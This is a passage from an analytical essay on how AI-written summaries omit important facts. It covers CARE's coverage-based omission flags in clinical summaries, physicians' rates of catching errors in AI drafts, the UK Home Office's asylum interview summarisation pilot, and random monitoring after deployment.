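| Consultations | 29.3% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
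| Hospital notes | 62.0% | 10.4% | 63.0% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 65.7% | 9.1% | 93.6% |
| Biomedical articles | 72.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% |

CARE seems useful for consultations and radiology findings. But on the three collections of long documents, a reviewer would have to read 62% to 72% of the source sentences, and 56% to 94% of the documents would still have an omission that CARE didn't show. In the discharge records, the hardest case, CARE showed about 236 of the 358 sentences and still missed around 20 labelled omissions per record, although some of the sentences repeat others.

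Checking coverage as well as importance saves some reading. Without a coverage score, the program shows every important sentence, including those already in the summary. When Bedi and colleagues adapted Kuwahara's importance-only approach to their own task, it had to show 57.3% of the sentences in consultations to meet the same guarantee, about twice as many as CARE did.

The guarantee covers the average document, so results for individual documents can be much worse. CARE missed 5.7% of the omissions in the average consultation, but in about 1 consultation in 20 it missed at least half the omissions.

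It also depends on whose labels define an omission. Bedi and colleagues rescored the 15 consultations labelled by two clinicians, without changing the thresholds. The average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels but 21.0% by the other's, which is well above the 15% target. The sample is small, but we should expect such a difference if clinicians disagree about what is important. A hospital could calibrate CARE on its own clinicians' labels, but it would first have to choose whose labels to use.

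More fundamentally, the guarantee covers omissions labelled important, not readers' decisions. If a file has 20 such omissions and CARE shows all but the failed audit, the loss is only 5%, better than CARE's target, and the officer still approves the wrong supplier. Bedi and colleagues note that the method could weight severe omissions more heavily, but they had no clinically validated weights.

In principle, a developer could calibrate the thresholds on readers' decisions, counting a loss whenever a reader decides differently from someone who has the full source. But readers would see different sentences under each pair of thresholds, so testing each pair would require new decisions from people who hadn't seen the source. Model readers could supply these decisions cheaply, though they may not change their decisions where people would.

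### Do human reviewers catch the rest?

Health systems generally present machine-written notes and summaries as drafts for a clinician to check. Kahl and colleagues, for example, say the physician is responsible for verifying the output of the chart-summary tool they studied. How well this safeguard works depends on how many errors physicians notice.

Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each of these drafts, and only one addressed the errors in all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them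 safe to use.

If reviewers of summaries did equally well, they would reduce a 1 in 1,000 rate of severe omissions to about 1 in 1,500. They might do worse, because a doctor can often tell from a patient's message what a good reply should contain, whereas someone reading a summary of a long record has no such clue unless they open the record.

Human review can be much more effective at catching other kinds of error than at catching omissions. The review *For the record*, which covers research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

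CARE's flags are supposed to make that easier. In Bedi and colleagues' trial, three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, and 37 of the 75 reviews included flags. The clinicians highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary, then edited the summary. They found 50.4% of the labelled omissions without flags and 79.0% with them, and reviews took just over 11 minutes either way.

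The 79.0% counts an omission as found if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). They highlighted about half of the sentences that CARE had flagged as omissions. They may have had good reason to skip the rest, because only 17.7% of those flags were true omissions by GPT-5's labels.

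The edited summaries give little sign that the flags helped. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of them, and by its labels the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The trial was small, its three readers were co-authors of the paper, and it used an earlier version of CARE, so a larger trial might well find a benefit. The reviewer also seems to matter a great deal, since without flags one clinician found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%.

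### A government pilot with asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, where a missing fact could be extremely serious. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who decides the claim. Officials are not supposed to decide from the summary alone.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024 of a tool that summarises transcripts. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first pilot and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript.

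Before any decision-maker saw the summaries, technical specialists checked them all and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible precaution for the applicants, but it means the pilot tested the tool combined with expert checking. Unless the Home Office keeps checking every summary or has improved the tool, decision-makers will see faulty summaries of the kind removed from the pilot. The evaluation doesn't give separate counts of removed summaries with omissions and those with false statements.

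The Home Office also reviewed a sample of the decisions. Similar proportions met its quality standard with and without the tool, and none of the reasons for failing a decision related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", which is too strong. If 90% of decisions normally pass, even a review of all 429 logged cases would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 10 percentage points or more. By the rule of three, finding no tool-related failures in 334 cases would still be consistent with a rate of almost 1 in 100.

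A quality review may also fail to reveal omissions, because a well-argued decision can pass even if the official would have decided differently after noticing another part of the transcript. To detect such effects, the Home Office could randomly assign officials to decide the same past cases with or without the summary, then check whether decisions differ more between the two groups than they ordinarily do between officials.

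The users' own views are weak evidence on this question. None of the eleven people interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people can't report the influence of a fact they never saw. In the survey after the first pilot, only 42% of the 26 respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it.

The evaluation acknowledges several limits, including that the two offices were not representative and the data were self-reported. It recommends fixing the known problems before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy and use continuously in the early stages, and doing a full evaluation after deployment. It doesn't set a maximum rate of omissions, so it is unclear what result would delay or stop the rollout. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2025), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that the department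 planned a full rollout for the new year.

Hospitals have used pilots to measure omissions directly. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes using a form that the researchers had developed with their institution's AI oversight committee. The form asked about accidental omissions separately from hallucinations, accidental inclusions and bias. The Home Office could have learned more from its 9% with a similar breakdown. The form relies on physicians to notice what is missing, but they had at least been at the consultation.

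### Telling readers what is missing

If testers can't anticipate every reader, the summary can at least help readers notice a gap. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that whether readers can recover the missing context matters more than how much information an AI summary removes. They propose that AI tools for searching the scientific literature report how much they removed and how recoverable the omissions are.

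As with a coverage score, the purchasing officer could not tell from the amount alone whether the failed audit is missing. A note such as "Not covered: safety audits (page 40), insurance, closures, payment terms" would be far more helpful. It would also help the manager who needs parts in August, even though the developer never thought of that decision. But the note could also omit things, and readers might ignore it. Testing it as another version in the four-group experiment would show whether it protects decisions as much as restoring the fact does.

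References to the source help in a similar way. The Home Office's summaries didn't include references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said that this limited the time they saved. An official who followed a reference back to the transcript might also find a missing fact near the cited passage.

Asylum applicants don't learn when officials use the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. An applicant knows what they said in the interview, so they might spot a missing fact if they could see the summary. The immigration-law website EIN reports a legal opinion that the tools create new text instead of just organising existing information, which could give applicants grounds to challenge decisions.

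Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for the Home Office to list the tools in the government's public register of algorithms and for the immigration inspectorate to investigate them independently. The campaign group also wants remedies for affected applicants and detailed guidance for caseworkers before any future deployment. These measures would make errors easier to challenge, but an investigation would find omissions only if it compared summaries with transcripts.

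### Monitoring after release

Monitoring has a great advantage over testing because the documents, readers and decisions are real. It can also build up a large sample gradually. Checking 60 random summaries a week against their sources gives 3,120 in a year. If the reviewers are thorough and find no severe omissions, that is enough to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries has one.

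The sample has to be random, because user complaints, though easier to collect, will mostly concern errors that users can see. If the vendor replaces the underlying model halfway through the year, the earlier checks are weak evidence about the new version and the count should start again. Automatic flags also need rechecking on local documents, since thresholds that worked on a benchmark produced many more false alarms on commercial notes. CARE's omission thresholds transferred better. When Bedi and colleagues applied thresholds from one of their five collections to another, the results stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover such transfers.

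When Members of Parliament asked how the Home Office monitors early use of its tools, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, began his reply by stressing that decision-makers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. That rule limits how much they depend on the summary, but only monitoring can show whether they still read the transcript carefully when they have a summary. One way to check is to have a second official decide a random sample of cases from the transcript alone, then look for facts the summary left out wherever the two decisions differ.

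Even good monitoring finds only a small share of the failures. If a health system produces 100,000 summaries a year and 1 in 1,000 has a severe omission, about 100 will have one. A random check of 3,000 summaries would include about three of these, and clinicians may already have acted on all three by then.
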